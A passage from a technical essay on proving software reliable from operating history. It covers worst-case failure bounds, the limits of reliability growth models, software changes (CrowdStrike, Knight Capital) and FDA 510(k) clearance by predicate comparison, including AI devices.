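The bound also limits an average, so it is not comparable with a 95% confidence bound. In the worst case, each fault has a 37% chance of surviving the 100,000 hours. A fault that survives adds 1 in 100,000 per hour to the failure rate, nearly three times its average contribution.

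Bishop and Bloomfield make three assumptions and consider what happens when each fails.

- Removing one fault leaves the others' failure rates unchanged, and these rates stay the same over time, so the pattern of use must be stable. If customers move on to a new mode of use, the clock effectively restarts for the faults that only this mode can trigger. The failure rate can jump, and the bound applies again only after customers have used all the modes for long enough.
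- Developers detect every failure and find its cause immediately. If each fault has to cause *d* failures before they identify it, the bound becomes *Nd*/(*eT*). With five failures per fault, the example above rises from 7 to 37 in 100,000 per hour.
- Every correction works. If one adds a new fault at time *t*_c, that fault's contribution at a later time *T* is at most 1/(*e*(*T* − *t*_c)). This becomes small eventually, but it can be very large just after the correction.

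The bound is usually pessimistic because it assumes that all the faults have the worst possible rate at once. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the bound is at most 4.2 times too high. For the mix of faults in Adams's first product, the expected failure rate never exceeds about 57% of the bound.

Their checks against real data give the theory moderate support. In the PODS experiment, testers ran three versions of a program side by side on inputs with a stable distribution, and found 31 distinct faults. Most times to failure were longer than the bound required. One was far shorter, and that failure came from a fault that a correction had introduced.

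Two data sets collected by Musa fitted less well. The average time between failures fluctuated widely and sometimes fell below the bound, perhaps because testers had moved on to new kinds of test. In data from the Tropico-R telephone switch, reliability was at times more than ten times better than the bound, but it dropped after long use, apparently when customers installed new switches.

In all of these checks, Bishop and Bloomfield knew how many faults had been found by the end. They used the exact number for PODS and 1.5 times the known number for the others. A supplier has to estimate the number before release, and these checks did not test how accurately anyone can do that.

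The supplier can reduce the pessimism by measuring the initial failure rate and assuming that the rates of individual faults follow a gamma distribution. For the telephone switch, this version started from a rate of about one failure a day and was accurate to within a factor of three when failures had fallen to about one a year. It is also more prone to error, because it assumes that the first measured rate is typical of later use. *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, also by Bishop and Bloomfield, obtains a less pessimistic bound by assuming a log-normal distribution, which earlier research on faults had suggested. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* extends the original theory to the worst-case chance that the program will run for a further period without failing.

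### Why growth models can't support very low failure rates

Debugging becomes less productive as it goes on. Littlewood gives figures for a command and control system whose developers estimated its mean time to failure as they tested and corrected it.

| Failures so far | Total running time (seconds) | Estimated mean time to failure (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
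| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

From the first row to the last, the running time grew nearly twelvefold but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. If this trend continued, each doubling of the mean would require almost quadrupling the total running time. Reaching a mean of 100,000 hours, the minimum for SIL 1, would take more than 70 million years. A trend extended that far is untrustworthy, and nobody should rely on such a trend to support a SIL 1 claim.

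Littlewood found the same pattern in every data set his research centre had analysed. The pattern fits Adams's figures, because the remaining faults become harder to find and less worth removing. Another of Littlewood's examples, a system in operational use, reached about one failure in 100 hours. He couldn't tell whether its failure rate would keep falling towards zero or level off once corrections added as many faults as they removed.

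His most serious objection concerns the last correction. The operating record before it cannot show whether it introduced a new fault, and such a fault could be arbitrarily bad. Even if 99 of the previous 100 corrections had worked, there would be about a 1% chance that the latest one had made the software worse, which is a large risk when the claim is one failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood's cautious solution is to restart the failure-free count after every correction.

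Bishop and Bloomfield's theory suggests that new faults matter little in the long run. The two views are compatible when the assessor considers the time since the last correction. In the example with 20 faults and 100,000 hours, a fault introduced 100 hours ago could contribute up to 37 failures per 10,000 hours, which is 50 times the bound for all the original faults combined. Its largest possible contribution falls to the SIL 1 limit only after about 37,000 hours without another correction.

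Very reliable software fails too rarely for anyone to check a reliability growth model's predictions. A product at the SIL 1 limit would need about 10 million hours of operation to produce 100 failures for a u-plot. The supplier could support the claim that the product meets that limit directly, at 95% confidence, with 300,000 failure-free hours on the final version.

### Decisions the models can help with

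Growth models are more useful when software fails often enough to test their predictions and its failures do little harm. The developers of a booking system that fails every few days can use one to estimate whether another month of testing will halve the failure rate, or how many support staff they will need after release. They can check the forecast within weeks and switch models if it was wrong.

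Developers of safety-critical software have also used reliability growth predictions. Schneidewind (1997), in *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software*, combined them with safety criteria, risk analysis and rules for when to stop testing the Space Shuttle's flight software. He argued that the predictions could increase trust in such software. They can add to other evidence, but Littlewood's objections still apply if a supplier offers them as the main evidence for a very low failure rate.

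A growth model can be stronger evidence against a claim than for it. If the gaps between failures are getting shorter despite the corrections, either the corrections are adding faults or the way people use the software has changed. An assessor can reject the claim on that basis without knowing which is the cause.

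## How much history survives a software change

Littlewood advises restarting the failure-free count after every correction to the software. A supplier can instead keep the history of the parts that a change didn't affect, or argue that the new version is no worse than the old one and carry over some of the old version's record. The same choice arises when the configuration, data, compiler or hardware changes, since any of these can alter what the running system does.

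### Restarting the count

Restarting the count of operating hours after each change is the easiest option to justify, because the supplier only has to show which version ran on which unit and when, and then add up the hours since the change. The difficulty is collecting enough hours before the next change.

Suppose a supplier has 1,000 units that run day and night, and updates their software every quarter. Each version then runs for at most 1,000 × 8,760 ÷ 4 hours, or 2.19 million hours. A claim of at most one failure in a million hours needs 3 million failure-free hours at 95% confidence, so no version will run long enough to support the claim, even if it never fails.

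| Time between updates | Most hours per version | Failures per million hours the record can rule out (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.76 million | More than 0.34 |
| 6 months | 4.38 million | More than 0.68 |
| 3 months | 2.19 million | More than 1.4 |
| 1 month | 730,000 | More than 4.1 |
| 1 week | 168,000 | More than 18 |

With weekly updates, the supplier can't even support SIL 1, which allows 10 failures per million hours.

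The table also overstates how useful the evidence is, because each total is complete only on the day the supplier replaces the version. With yearly updates, the 1,000 units reach 3 million hours after 125 days, which leaves 240 days when customers can rely on the evidence. Six-monthly updates leave only about 57. A supplier that updates every quarter and wants the evidence by the middle of each quarter needs about 2,740 units.

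Restarting the count of operating hours after a failure can be too lenient. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright, who found it more conservative to keep the failure and the earlier successes on the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. Which choice is stricter depends on when the failure happened. To support a claim of one failure in a million hours, a record with one failure needs 4.7 million hours in total, while a clean record needs 3 million. If the failure came after 200,000 hours, keeping it on the record requires another 4.5 million hours, which is stricter than restarting. If it came after 2.5 million hours, keeping it requires only 2.2 million more, so restarting is stricter. A cautious assessor can calculate both figures and ask for the larger.

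Restarting also fails if nobody realises that the software has changed in a way that matters.

### CrowdStrike's content update

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a security program that runs on customers' computers and detects attacks. The company updates the sensor's code occasionally, but sends out files of detection rules much more quickly to keep up with new threats. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes these rules as "configuration data" and "not code or a kernel driver". On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed Windows computers that received it.

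The fault had been in the sensor since February 2024, when version 7.11 introduced a new type of rule. The definition of this type listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. This did no harm at first, because every rule of this type accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor did not read it. One of the new rules in July required a particular value there. When the sensor tried to read the 21st input, it went past the end of the list and crashed the computer. A separate program that checked new rules had passed this one because it was also written for 21 inputs.

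According to CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report*, the company based the July release on its testing before the first release in March, its trust in the checking program, and the success of earlier releases. All four earlier rules of this type, one released on 5 March and three in April, had worked as expected.

In Bishop and Povyakalo's terms, rules that use the 21st field were a class with no past demands. Four and a half months of use, on any number of computers, therefore gave no upper bound on how often the sensor would fail on such a rule. The company's automated tests had the same gap, because all 12 test cases also used the wildcard.

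A supplier could have restarted the sensor's count at version 7.11 and still have missed this, because the code didn't change between February and July. An assessor therefore has to treat new data as a change if it can make the program do something it hasn't done before. CrowdStrike has since added a test of each field using a non-wildcard value, and a check in the sensor that stops it from reading past the end of the list. The check is the stronger measure because it also works for mismatches that nobody has thought to test.

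### Keeping the history of unaffected parts

A supplier that changes one part of a product needs an impact analysis to avoid restarting the count of operating history for the whole product. The analysis identifies the functions and evidence that the change could affect. The analyst starts from the changed item and traces everything that calls it, reads or writes its data, or shares memory, processor time or timing with it. The supplier then has to show that the remaining parts are separate, for example because the hardware prevents the changed code from writing to their memory.

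In Ladkin's temperature sensor example, version 1.4 crashed when its error log overflowed. The supplier fixes the log and performs an impact analysis, but Ladkin says it still can't claim that version 1.5 is proven in use, because 1.4 was "disproven in use" and nobody knows what other faults remain. Even after the supplier separates the measuring code from the logger, it persuades the assessors with formal verification rather than earlier operating hours.

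The arithmetic supports him. Suppose the measuring code has run for 500,000 hours without failure and the new logger for 50,000, and a failure of either would stop the sensor. These records put an upper bound of 6 failures per million hours on the measuring code and 60 on the logger. The bound for the whole sensor is also 60, the same as the supplier would get by restarting the count for everything.

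Keeping part of the history is useful in two situations. If the changed part cannot affect the safety function, the function's whole record still applies. If it can, the supplier can test the changed part on its own, perhaps much faster than the complete product can run, and combine those results with the old record for the unchanged parts.

The effects of a compiler change are harder to confine. Ladkin points out that a compiler can introduce quirks into the machine code that are not in the source code, and that the linker or processor can add others. After a switch to a new compiler, comparing the source code will show no differences, even though every instruction the processor runs may have changed. The supplier has to compare the machine code instead. If much of it differs, no part of the software can keep its operating history.

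### Knight Capital

An impact analysis can also go wrong by leaving out code that nobody uses any more. Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost over $460 million this way on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the stock exchanges. One of the program's functions, Power Peg, kept a running count of the shares bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was complete.

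In July 2012, Knight replaced Power Peg with new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight didn't require anyone to check. When flagged orders reached that server, they switched on Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades.

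Power Peg had not run once in the seven years of trading between the 2005 change and July 2012, so the absence of this failure in that period was no evidence that Power Peg was safe. An impact analysis in 2005 would have listed Power Peg among the functions that relied on the count, and one in 2012 would have included a check for other code that responded to the flag. Both checks apply to unused code as much as to used code, as long as something can still call it.

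Knight had also installed the new code in stages, a few servers at a time from 27 July. This gave no protection, because the flagged orders didn't arrive until the exchange's programme started on 1 August. The only real warning came that morning before the market opened, when Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's first enforcement action under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

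A missed update like the one on that server can also make operating history inaccurate. If a supplier believes all its units run version 1.5 when an eighth of them still run 1.4, it will credit the new version with hours that were run on 1.4. Each unit should report its own version, preferably with a checksum of the installed code.

### Arguing that the new version is no worse

Small changes seldom make software much less reliable, so discarding the whole operating record after each one wastes useful evidence. French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to the old one in safety, but this requirement doesn't establish how much the old system's record counts as evidence about the new one. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, work out how much of that record an assessor can justifiably keep.

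In their main example, the new version must fail at most once in 100 million demands, and the assessor wants 95% confidence in this. The assessor begins with two beliefs based on other evidence:

- a 90% confidence, from the way developers built the software, that each version meets a much stricter goal of one failure in 10 billion demands;
- a 95% confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one.

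Many different sets of detailed beliefs would fit these two statements. Salako and colleagues look for the set that gives the least confidence in the new version once the failure-free demands are in. In this example, the worst case consists of four possibilities. There is an 85% chance that both versions just meet the strict goal, a 5% chance that both just miss the requirement, and a 5% chance that the old version is almost perfect while the new one just misses the requirement. In the remaining 5%, the old version fails on every demand, which its first success rules out. After *n*_A clean demands on the old version and *n*_B on the new one, the confidence is

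$$\frac{0.85\,e^{-g(n_A+n_B)}}{0.85\,e^{-g(n_A+n_B)} + 0.05\,e^{-p(n_A+n_B)} + 0.05\,e^{-p\,n_B}}$$

where *p* is the required limit of 10⁻⁸ and *g* is the goal of 10⁻¹⁰.

The new version would need 75.5 million failure-free demands if it were judged only on those demands and the belief about its development. Without that belief, the 3/*p* rule would require 300 million. The formula shows how the old version's record changes the first figure.

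| Clean demands on the old version | Clean demands the new version needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81 million |
| 75.5 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

With 460 million clean demands on the old version, the new one needs 17 million, less than a quarter of what it would need without the old record. This is about the largest reduction the old record can give. In the last row, a longer clean record leaves the supplier with more testing to do than no record at all. This happens because, after 10 billion clean demands, the old version is probably almost perfect, and the assessor never ruled out that the new version is bad in exactly that case. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to such a belief, but point out that it is consistent with the assessor's two statements.

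Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove the problem by using a stronger statement, that the new version is 95% likely to be no worse than the old one, however good the old one is. Whether the supplier can justify this depends on the change. If the supplier has added an independent monitor that can shut the system down, the new system should fail only on demands where the old one would have failed too. The statement is then reasonable, apart from the chance of a design mistake. If the supplier has rewritten the program using better methods, it knows only that programs built that way are usually better, which doesn't support the stronger statement about this program.

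With the stronger statement, a longer record on the old version never reduces confidence in the new one, but it can't raise confidence in an untested new version above 95%, the chance that the change did no harm. For 99% confidence, the new version would still need about 167 million failure-free demands of its own, compared with 242 million if it had no predecessor.

The natural source for the 95% is the supplier's record of similar changes. If 2 of its last 40 changes made the software worse, that suggests 95%, but with so few changes the true share of harmful ones could be as high as 17%. The supplier also has to know which changes did harm, and it might not have noticed a small loss of reliability. The mathematics is sound, but this seems to be the weakest part of the method in practice, because few suppliers are likely to have the figure it requires.

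An informal argument that a new version is no worse than the old one leaves room for doubt, and even a small doubt can greatly increase the estimated chance of failure. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate the effect. Suppose the old version is known to fail once in 10,000 demands, and the assessor is 99% sure that the new one is no worse. In the other 1% of cases, the new version could fail every time. In the worst case, its chance of failing on the next demand is therefore about 1 in 99, a hundred times the old figure. A few hundred demands without a failure would rule out a version as bad as that, which is a good reason to test even a trivial change.

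They also warn assessors against starting from their beliefs about the old version when they test the new one, even if the new one is certainly better. Suppose the old version was equally likely to be perfect or to fail on half of all demands, and in the second case the supplier has cut the failure rate to one in 1,000 demands. An assessor who starts from the old beliefs will be practically certain after 100 clean demands that the software is perfect. But the improvement has made any remaining fault harder to find by testing. Software that fails once in 1,000 demands passes 100 of them about 90% of the time, so the chance that the new version is imperfect has only fallen from 50% to 48%.

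### Going back to the earlier version

A supplier can also undo the change. In November 2025, under a directive from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, many aircraft in the Airbus A320 family returned to an earlier version of their flight-control software.

Going back to the earlier version has an advantage over making a new correction, because the earlier version already has operating history. That history counts only if everything around the software is unchanged, including the hardware, the data and the way people use the system. Going back also restores the earlier version's faults, including any that the newer version corrected, so somebody has to compare the known faults of the two versions.

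Knight made its losses worse by returning to the earlier version of its software. According to the SEC, as staff tried to stop the unwanted trades, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had received it correctly. The earlier version still contained Power Peg, so further flagged orders switched it on there too. That version's record came from a time when nobody was sending orders with that flag. A supplier that wants to be able to return to an old version has to test the return under current conditions beforehand.

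### Security updates

This gives suppliers a reason to change their software as rarely as possible, which conflicts with the need to fix security vulnerabilities. A supplier that refuses an update to preserve a record of 3 million failure-free hours leaves its customers exposed to publicly known attacks.

Refusing the update doesn't really preserve the evidence either. Attackers choose inputs because they make the software fail, so once a vulnerability is public, inputs that had never occurred can quickly become common. The operating record is still evidence about accidental failures, but it can't show that deliberate ones will be rare. Past operating hours are therefore a poor reason to delay a correction to equipment that an attacker can reach.

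The case for delaying a security update is stronger when an attacker has no way in. A sensor wired directly to a controller, with no network connection and behind a locked door, gains little from a quick update and could lose a good operating record. The supplier still has to check that the sensor really is isolated and that maintenance laptops don't provide another route.

For everything else, separating the parts of the software helps more than delaying updates. If the part that handles network traffic is separate from the safety function, the supplier can update it every week without restarting the safety function's operating history. CrowdStrike's sensor was not separated this way from the computers it protected, so a fault in reading one rule crashed the whole machine.

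Urgent updates can also go out in stages. CrowdStrike now sends new rules to successively larger groups of computers, monitors each group before moving on, and lets customers choose when and where to install them. Each stage starts a new count of operating hours with a modest target. A thousand computers running for a day without a crash support a claim of at most one crash in 8,000 hours. That rate is far from meeting SIL 1, but such a trial would have been more than enough to catch the July fault, which crashed a computer the next time the operating system sent the sensor the relevant kind of notification. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) propose a similar approach for autonomous vehicles, aiming first for moderate but useful confidence rather than a level that only extensive use could support.

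## Medical devices cleared by comparison with an earlier device

In the United States, a company can get a new medical device cleared by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The earlier device is called the predicate device and can come from another company. This route is called 510(k), after a section of the law. According to Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, about 98% of the devices that need FDA review before sale take it. Nearly all the others go through premarket approval, in which the maker has to show independently that the device is safe and effective.

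### The steps of a 510(k)

US law sorts devices into three classes by how much control they need. Class I devices need only general controls, such as good manufacturing practice. Class II devices also need special controls, which can include performance standards and patient registries. Class III devices typically need premarket approval. A device of a new type starts in Class III, but a finding that it is substantially equivalent to an earlier device (its predicate) puts it in the same class as that device.

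FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), its guidance for makers and reviewers, divides the decision into steps.

1. The maker chooses a predicate. This can be a device sold before 28 May 1976, when Congress passed the device law, one that FDA has moved down from Class III, or one that itself came through 510(k). It can't be a device that FDA has removed from the market.
2. The maker shows that both devices have the same intended use.
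3. FDA compares their materials, design, energy source and other features. If these are the same, the new device is equivalent.
4. If they differ, FDA asks whether the differences raise new questions of safety and effectiveness. If so, the device can't use this route with that predicate.
5. If not, the maker supplies performance data. FDA checks that the test methods are acceptable and that the results show the new device to be as safe and effective as one already on the market.

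A device cleared for destroying heart tissue, for example, can't be the predicate for a similar device that treats atrial fibrillation, because the treatment requires a maze of long scars in the heart, which carries a higher risk of damage, and the maker has to show that the treatment works. Replacing a mechanical tool for dissecting embryos with a laser raises a new question at step 4, because the laser's heat could harm the embryo.

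FDA rarely rejects a device at step 4, and only about 10% of its rejections are for a new intended use. The outcome therefore depends largely on the performance data. FDA asks for the least burdensome evidence that is sufficient. It starts with a description of the device and moves on to laboratory tests (including software validation), then animal studies and finally clinical data, only as needed. In 2014 its main review office asked for clinical data in fewer than 10% of submissions. Tests on patients may be necessary if, for example, there is a change in how software analyses a patient's anatomy.

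Some devices also need tests of how people use them. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, says it was not always clear which 510(k) devices needed these tests. FDA issued final guidance on the subject in May 2026.

### What the new device borrows

FDA says that when it clears a new device by comparison with a predicate, it relies partly on its earlier finding of a reasonable assurance that the predicate is safe and effective. It doesn't require the predicate to have a minimum number of units in use, a minimum time in operation or a maximum failure rate, and a predicate cleared last month is legally as acceptable as one that hospitals have used for 30 years.

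Operating history can still matter, because FDA may accept more limited testing for types of device that have a long history of safe use and work in a well-understood way. Under its rules, "reports of significant human experience with a marketed device" also count as valid scientific evidence if qualified experts can fairly draw conclusions from them. Isolated case reports and reports with too little detail to evaluate do not count. These distinctions would be familiar to an engineer making a proven-in-use claim, who would also have to say how many hours of operation were enough.

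### Whether equivalence shows safety

The best-known criticism comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). Medtronic argued that federal regulation of its device barred a claim of negligent design. The Court let the claim proceed, partly because the 510(k) process is "focused on equivalence, not safety". It quoted an article's point that if the earlier device is dangerous or ineffective, the later one may be too. The Court later ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that premarket approval does bar claims challenging a device's safety.

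Bexis (2017), a lawyer who defends manufacturers, doubts that the description in *Lohr* still holds, if it was ever true of clearances in the 1980s. He has a point, because Congress wrote the present test into law in 1990, and it requires data on safety and effectiveness when the technology differs significantly. But the test still compares a new device with its predicate, and a device that is as safe as its predicate is still dangerous if the predicate is.

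FDA responds that it considers safety at each step. Its 1986 memorandum, *Premarket Notification Review Program*, quotes a congressional committee that wanted "substantially equivalent" read narrowly wherever safety required it. Special controls also matter, because a performance standard applies to every device of a type, regardless of the predicate's quality.

### How small differences add up

A cleared device can be the predicate for the next one, so small differences can accumulate over many generations. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes a cycle of clearances in which each device differs slightly from its predicate in technology or in the part of the body it treats. Researchers have blamed predicate creep for the clearance of surgical meshes and metal-on-metal hip implants, which include DePuy's ASR hip. The Institute of Medicine also criticised the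 510(k) route in a 2011 report.

Suppose the first device fails in a fraction *q*₀ of uses, and each comparison could miss an increase of a fraction *m*. After *k* generations, the failure rate could be as high as

$$q_k = q_0\,(1+m)^k$$

If the original device fails in 1% of uses and each descendant fails 10% more often than the device before it, the tenth descendant could fail in 2.6% of uses, even though every comparison found the two devices equivalent. Reliably telling a failure rate of 1% from one of 1.1% would take more than 100,000 uses of each device, far more than most makers could arrange before a sale. The 2.6% figure is the worst case, because makers also improve their devices. Comparing every generation with the same fixed standard would prevent this gradual increase, which is a good argument for special controls.

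FDA doesn't let a maker take the intended use from one predicate device and the technology from another. Otherwise, the maker could get clearance for a combination that nobody had ever sold.

*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* reports 183 descendants for Mersilene Mesh, which was on sale before the 1976 law, and more than 100 for each of ten other meshes. For two of these 11 meshes, both of which predate the law, FDA's website has no information on safety or effectiveness, and for six more it has no summary of the submission. The summaries for the other three mention laboratory tests without giving details and present no clinical data. FDA may have seen more than it published, but an outside assessor can't check the evidence on which the later clearances depend.

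### Recalled predicates

In a Class I recall, the most serious kind, the device is highly likely to cause serious harm or death. (Device classes are numbered the opposite way, with Class I the least risky.) Makers may legally use a device with such a recall as a predicate unless FDA itself has removed it from the market.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), a study in the medical journal *JAMA*, examined all 156 devices that had been cleared through 510(k) and had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. It traced each device's predicates and the later devices that had used the recalled device as a predicate.

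| Group | Number | With a Class I recall in the family |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled devices whose predicates the researchers could identify | 127 | 56 (44%) had a recalled predicate |
| Recalled devices that later became predicates | 104 | 50 (48%) had a recalled descendant |

Every device in the table had itself been recalled, so these percentages don't show that a recalled predicate is a warning sign. To test that, the researchers compared devices that had recalled predicates with matched devices that did not. Those with recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall later (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

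The new device may have inherited the predicate's fault. Or both may simply belong to a kind of device that is hard to make safe, and matching may not fully remove that effect. FDA said in a statement reported by The Hill that it takes steps against a new device if the maker hasn't adequately addressed the cause of the predicate's recall. That test is reasonable because a predicate whose maker recalled one bad batch of batteries may have a sound design.

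Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, studied recalls of 510(k) devices. According to MedTech Dive, devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81.2% more likely than average to be recalled. Devices with older predicates were less likely to be recalled. This fits the idea that long use is some evidence of dependability, though older predicates may also tend to be simpler products.

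### Low recall rates

Defenders of the 510(k) route can point out that serious recalls are uncommon. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration 510(k) Clearance and Premarket Approval* followed devices from 2008 to 2017. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) counted recalls of 3,194 devices cleared between 2008 and 2023.

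| Devices | Any recall | Class I recall |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k), within nine years | 12.6% | 0.9% |
| Premarket approval, within nine years | 32.0% | 5.8% |
| Plastic surgery devices cleared by 510(k) | 6.2% | 0.3% |

Premarket approval is mainly for riskier devices, so the lower recall rates for 510(k) devices don't show that comparison is a better form of review. The rates can, however, be used to convert the relative risk in the *JAMA* result into an absolute one. If a typical 510(k) device has a 0.9% chance of a Class I recall within nine years, a device with 6.4 times that risk has about a 5.8% chance. A ban on recalled predicates would therefore affect many devices that would never have had a serious recall. Asking the maker to explain how it dealt with the cause of the predicate's recall would be much less of a burden.

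Critics sometimes cite the share of serious recalls that involve devices cleared by 510(k). *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review, reports that these devices accounted for 80 of 113 of the most serious recalls between 2005 and 2009, or 71%. But if about 98% of reviewed devices take this route, they were underrepresented among these recalls.

Full premarket review doesn't prevent serious recalls either. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) describes research in which more than a third of high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the past decade had serious recalls. The researchers found no consistent characteristics that would have identified these devices in advance, which they saw as a reason to monitor devices more closely after sale.

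Recall rates are also a poor substitute for failure rates. Under-reporting lowers them too, because a recall happens only if somebody notices a problem, reports it and persuades the maker or FDA to act. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) called on FDA to address limitations in its oversight of the recall process. Evidence from before sale is often limited as well. Cardiovascular Business says in *Q&A*, an interview with the researcher Kushal Kadakia, that many heart devices recalled between 2013 and 2022 had reached the market without any clinical data.

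### FDA's advice on choosing a predicate

In 2018 FDA considered publishing a list of devices cleared by comparison with older predicates, starting with those more than ten years old. It changed its mind after public comments. FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023), a draft, explains that an older implant may have years of data on safe use, while more recent software may have better security. The draft recommends choosing a predicate that

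- FDA cleared on the basis of well-established test methods;
- still performs as safely as expected, according to reports of injuries, deaths and malfunctions;
- has no unresolved safety problem in its design or use;
- has had no recall because of its design.

For example, a maker that finds many reports of battery failures and serious injuries with one infusion pump should choose another as its predicate. If there is no other, the maker should explain how its own design deals with the problem.

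This brings operating history into the choice, but without measuring how much each device has been used. Suppose one pump has 40 reports from 100,000 units and another has 10 reports from 5,000 units. The second looks better in a search of the reports, but its report rate per unit is five times as high. The maker needs sales figures and running hours to see this, and a competitor is unlikely to provide them.

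MedSun, one of the databases that FDA recommends, has better sources than the others. The National Academies describe it as a network of 350 hospitals and other facilities, each with an engineer and a risk manager trained to recognise and report problems. Reports from a closely monitored group like this could be used to estimate the failure rate if the group also recorded hours of use.

The draft contains only recommendations and does not change the legal test. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still lists the draft as "under construction".

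### Software and AI models

When a new type of software has no suitable predicate, FDA can create a category for it, with special controls, and later products can use the first product as their predicate. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) reports two such categories, both in Class II since December 2023. One is for software that predicts how tissue will respond to ablation, and the other is for software that analyses pictures from a camera the patient swallows. The special controls for the second category address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives.

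Comparison is harder for generative AI, which can accept open-ended requests and give varying answers. In 2026 FDA gave at least two such products "breakthrough" status, which speeds up development and review but isn't clearance. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), both Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read draft preliminary reports on chest X-rays for a radiologist to review. Older AI products typically detect one finding. A program that detects only collapsed lungs would be a poor predicate for one that drafts the whole report, because the report can misdescribe or omit anything in the image.

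FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices on 18 August 2026 and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is neither policy nor draft guidance. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a "competency assessment" loosely based on how doctors train, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical conditions. FDA would adjust its requirements according to how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do.

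FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) lists repeated benchmark tests, checks for declining performance, and clinicians' reviews of a sample of the device's output. This change would give operating history a larger role than it has in a 510(k). To support a claim of at most one serious error in 1,000 reports at 95% confidence, clinicians would have to check 3,000 randomly chosen reports from the same version of the model and find no serious errors.

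### Updating a model within agreed limits

Makers of AI devices often want to update the model after clearance. If FDA agrees to a predetermined change control plan, the maker can make the updates the plan covers without a new 510(k) for each one. The plan has to specify the permitted changes, the test for each new version and the results that version must achieve.

If the plan allows each version of a model to find one percentage point less of the cancers than the last, ten updates could reduce its detection rate from 90% to 80%. A fixed minimum of 90% prevents this decline, but versions below the minimum can still pass by luck. If the test contains 500 cancers, a version with a true detection rate of 88% has about a 9% chance of reaching 90%. If the maker tries ten such versions, each on a new set of cases, the chance that at least one passes is more than 60%. The plan should therefore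 also limit the number of attempts or require a stricter result after each failure.

A plan that covers only retraining by the maker may miss other changes. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a generative AI device can change through its underlying model, its prompts, the way it retrieves information, or its guardrails. If another company supplies the underlying model and updates it on its own schedule, the device maker has to detect each update and repeat its tests, or keep using a fixed version.

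In its plans for fiscal 2026, FDA gave high priority to final guidance on change control plans and lower priority to final guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. AI is again among its priorities for fiscal 2027, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

### A 510(k) and the five premises

The claim for Ladkin's temperature sensor depended on five premises, and a 510(k) requires evidence for only some of them.

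| Premise | What FDA asks of the maker |
|---|---|
| Enough use | No minimum number of hours or units |
| Complete failure records | No count of the predicate's failures; the 2023 draft recommends searching public reports |
| Matching future use | The same intended use, with close attention to changes in patients, part of the body and setting, but no comparison of how often each condition occurs |
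| No time-dependent surprises | No general requirement, though a change from periodic to continuous monitoring gets extra attention |
| The same software | Not required; performance data have to cover any significant differences |

The third premise is the one that a 510(k) handles best. An operational profile should include changes such as a move from hospital to home, or from adults to children, and FDA may decide that such a change creates a new intended use. But having the same intended use is not enough. A reviewer of the Therac-25 would also have had to notice at step 3 that some of the Therac-20's hardware interlocks were missing, and ask for evidence about the software that replaced them.

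A maker could use Salako and colleagues' method for new versions of software to turn the comparison into an argument from operating history. The performance data in a 510(k) could help justify confidence that the new device is no worse than its predicate. A count of the predicate's failure-free use is harder to obtain, especially when the predicate is a competitor's device.

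## Self-driving fleets whose software keeps changing

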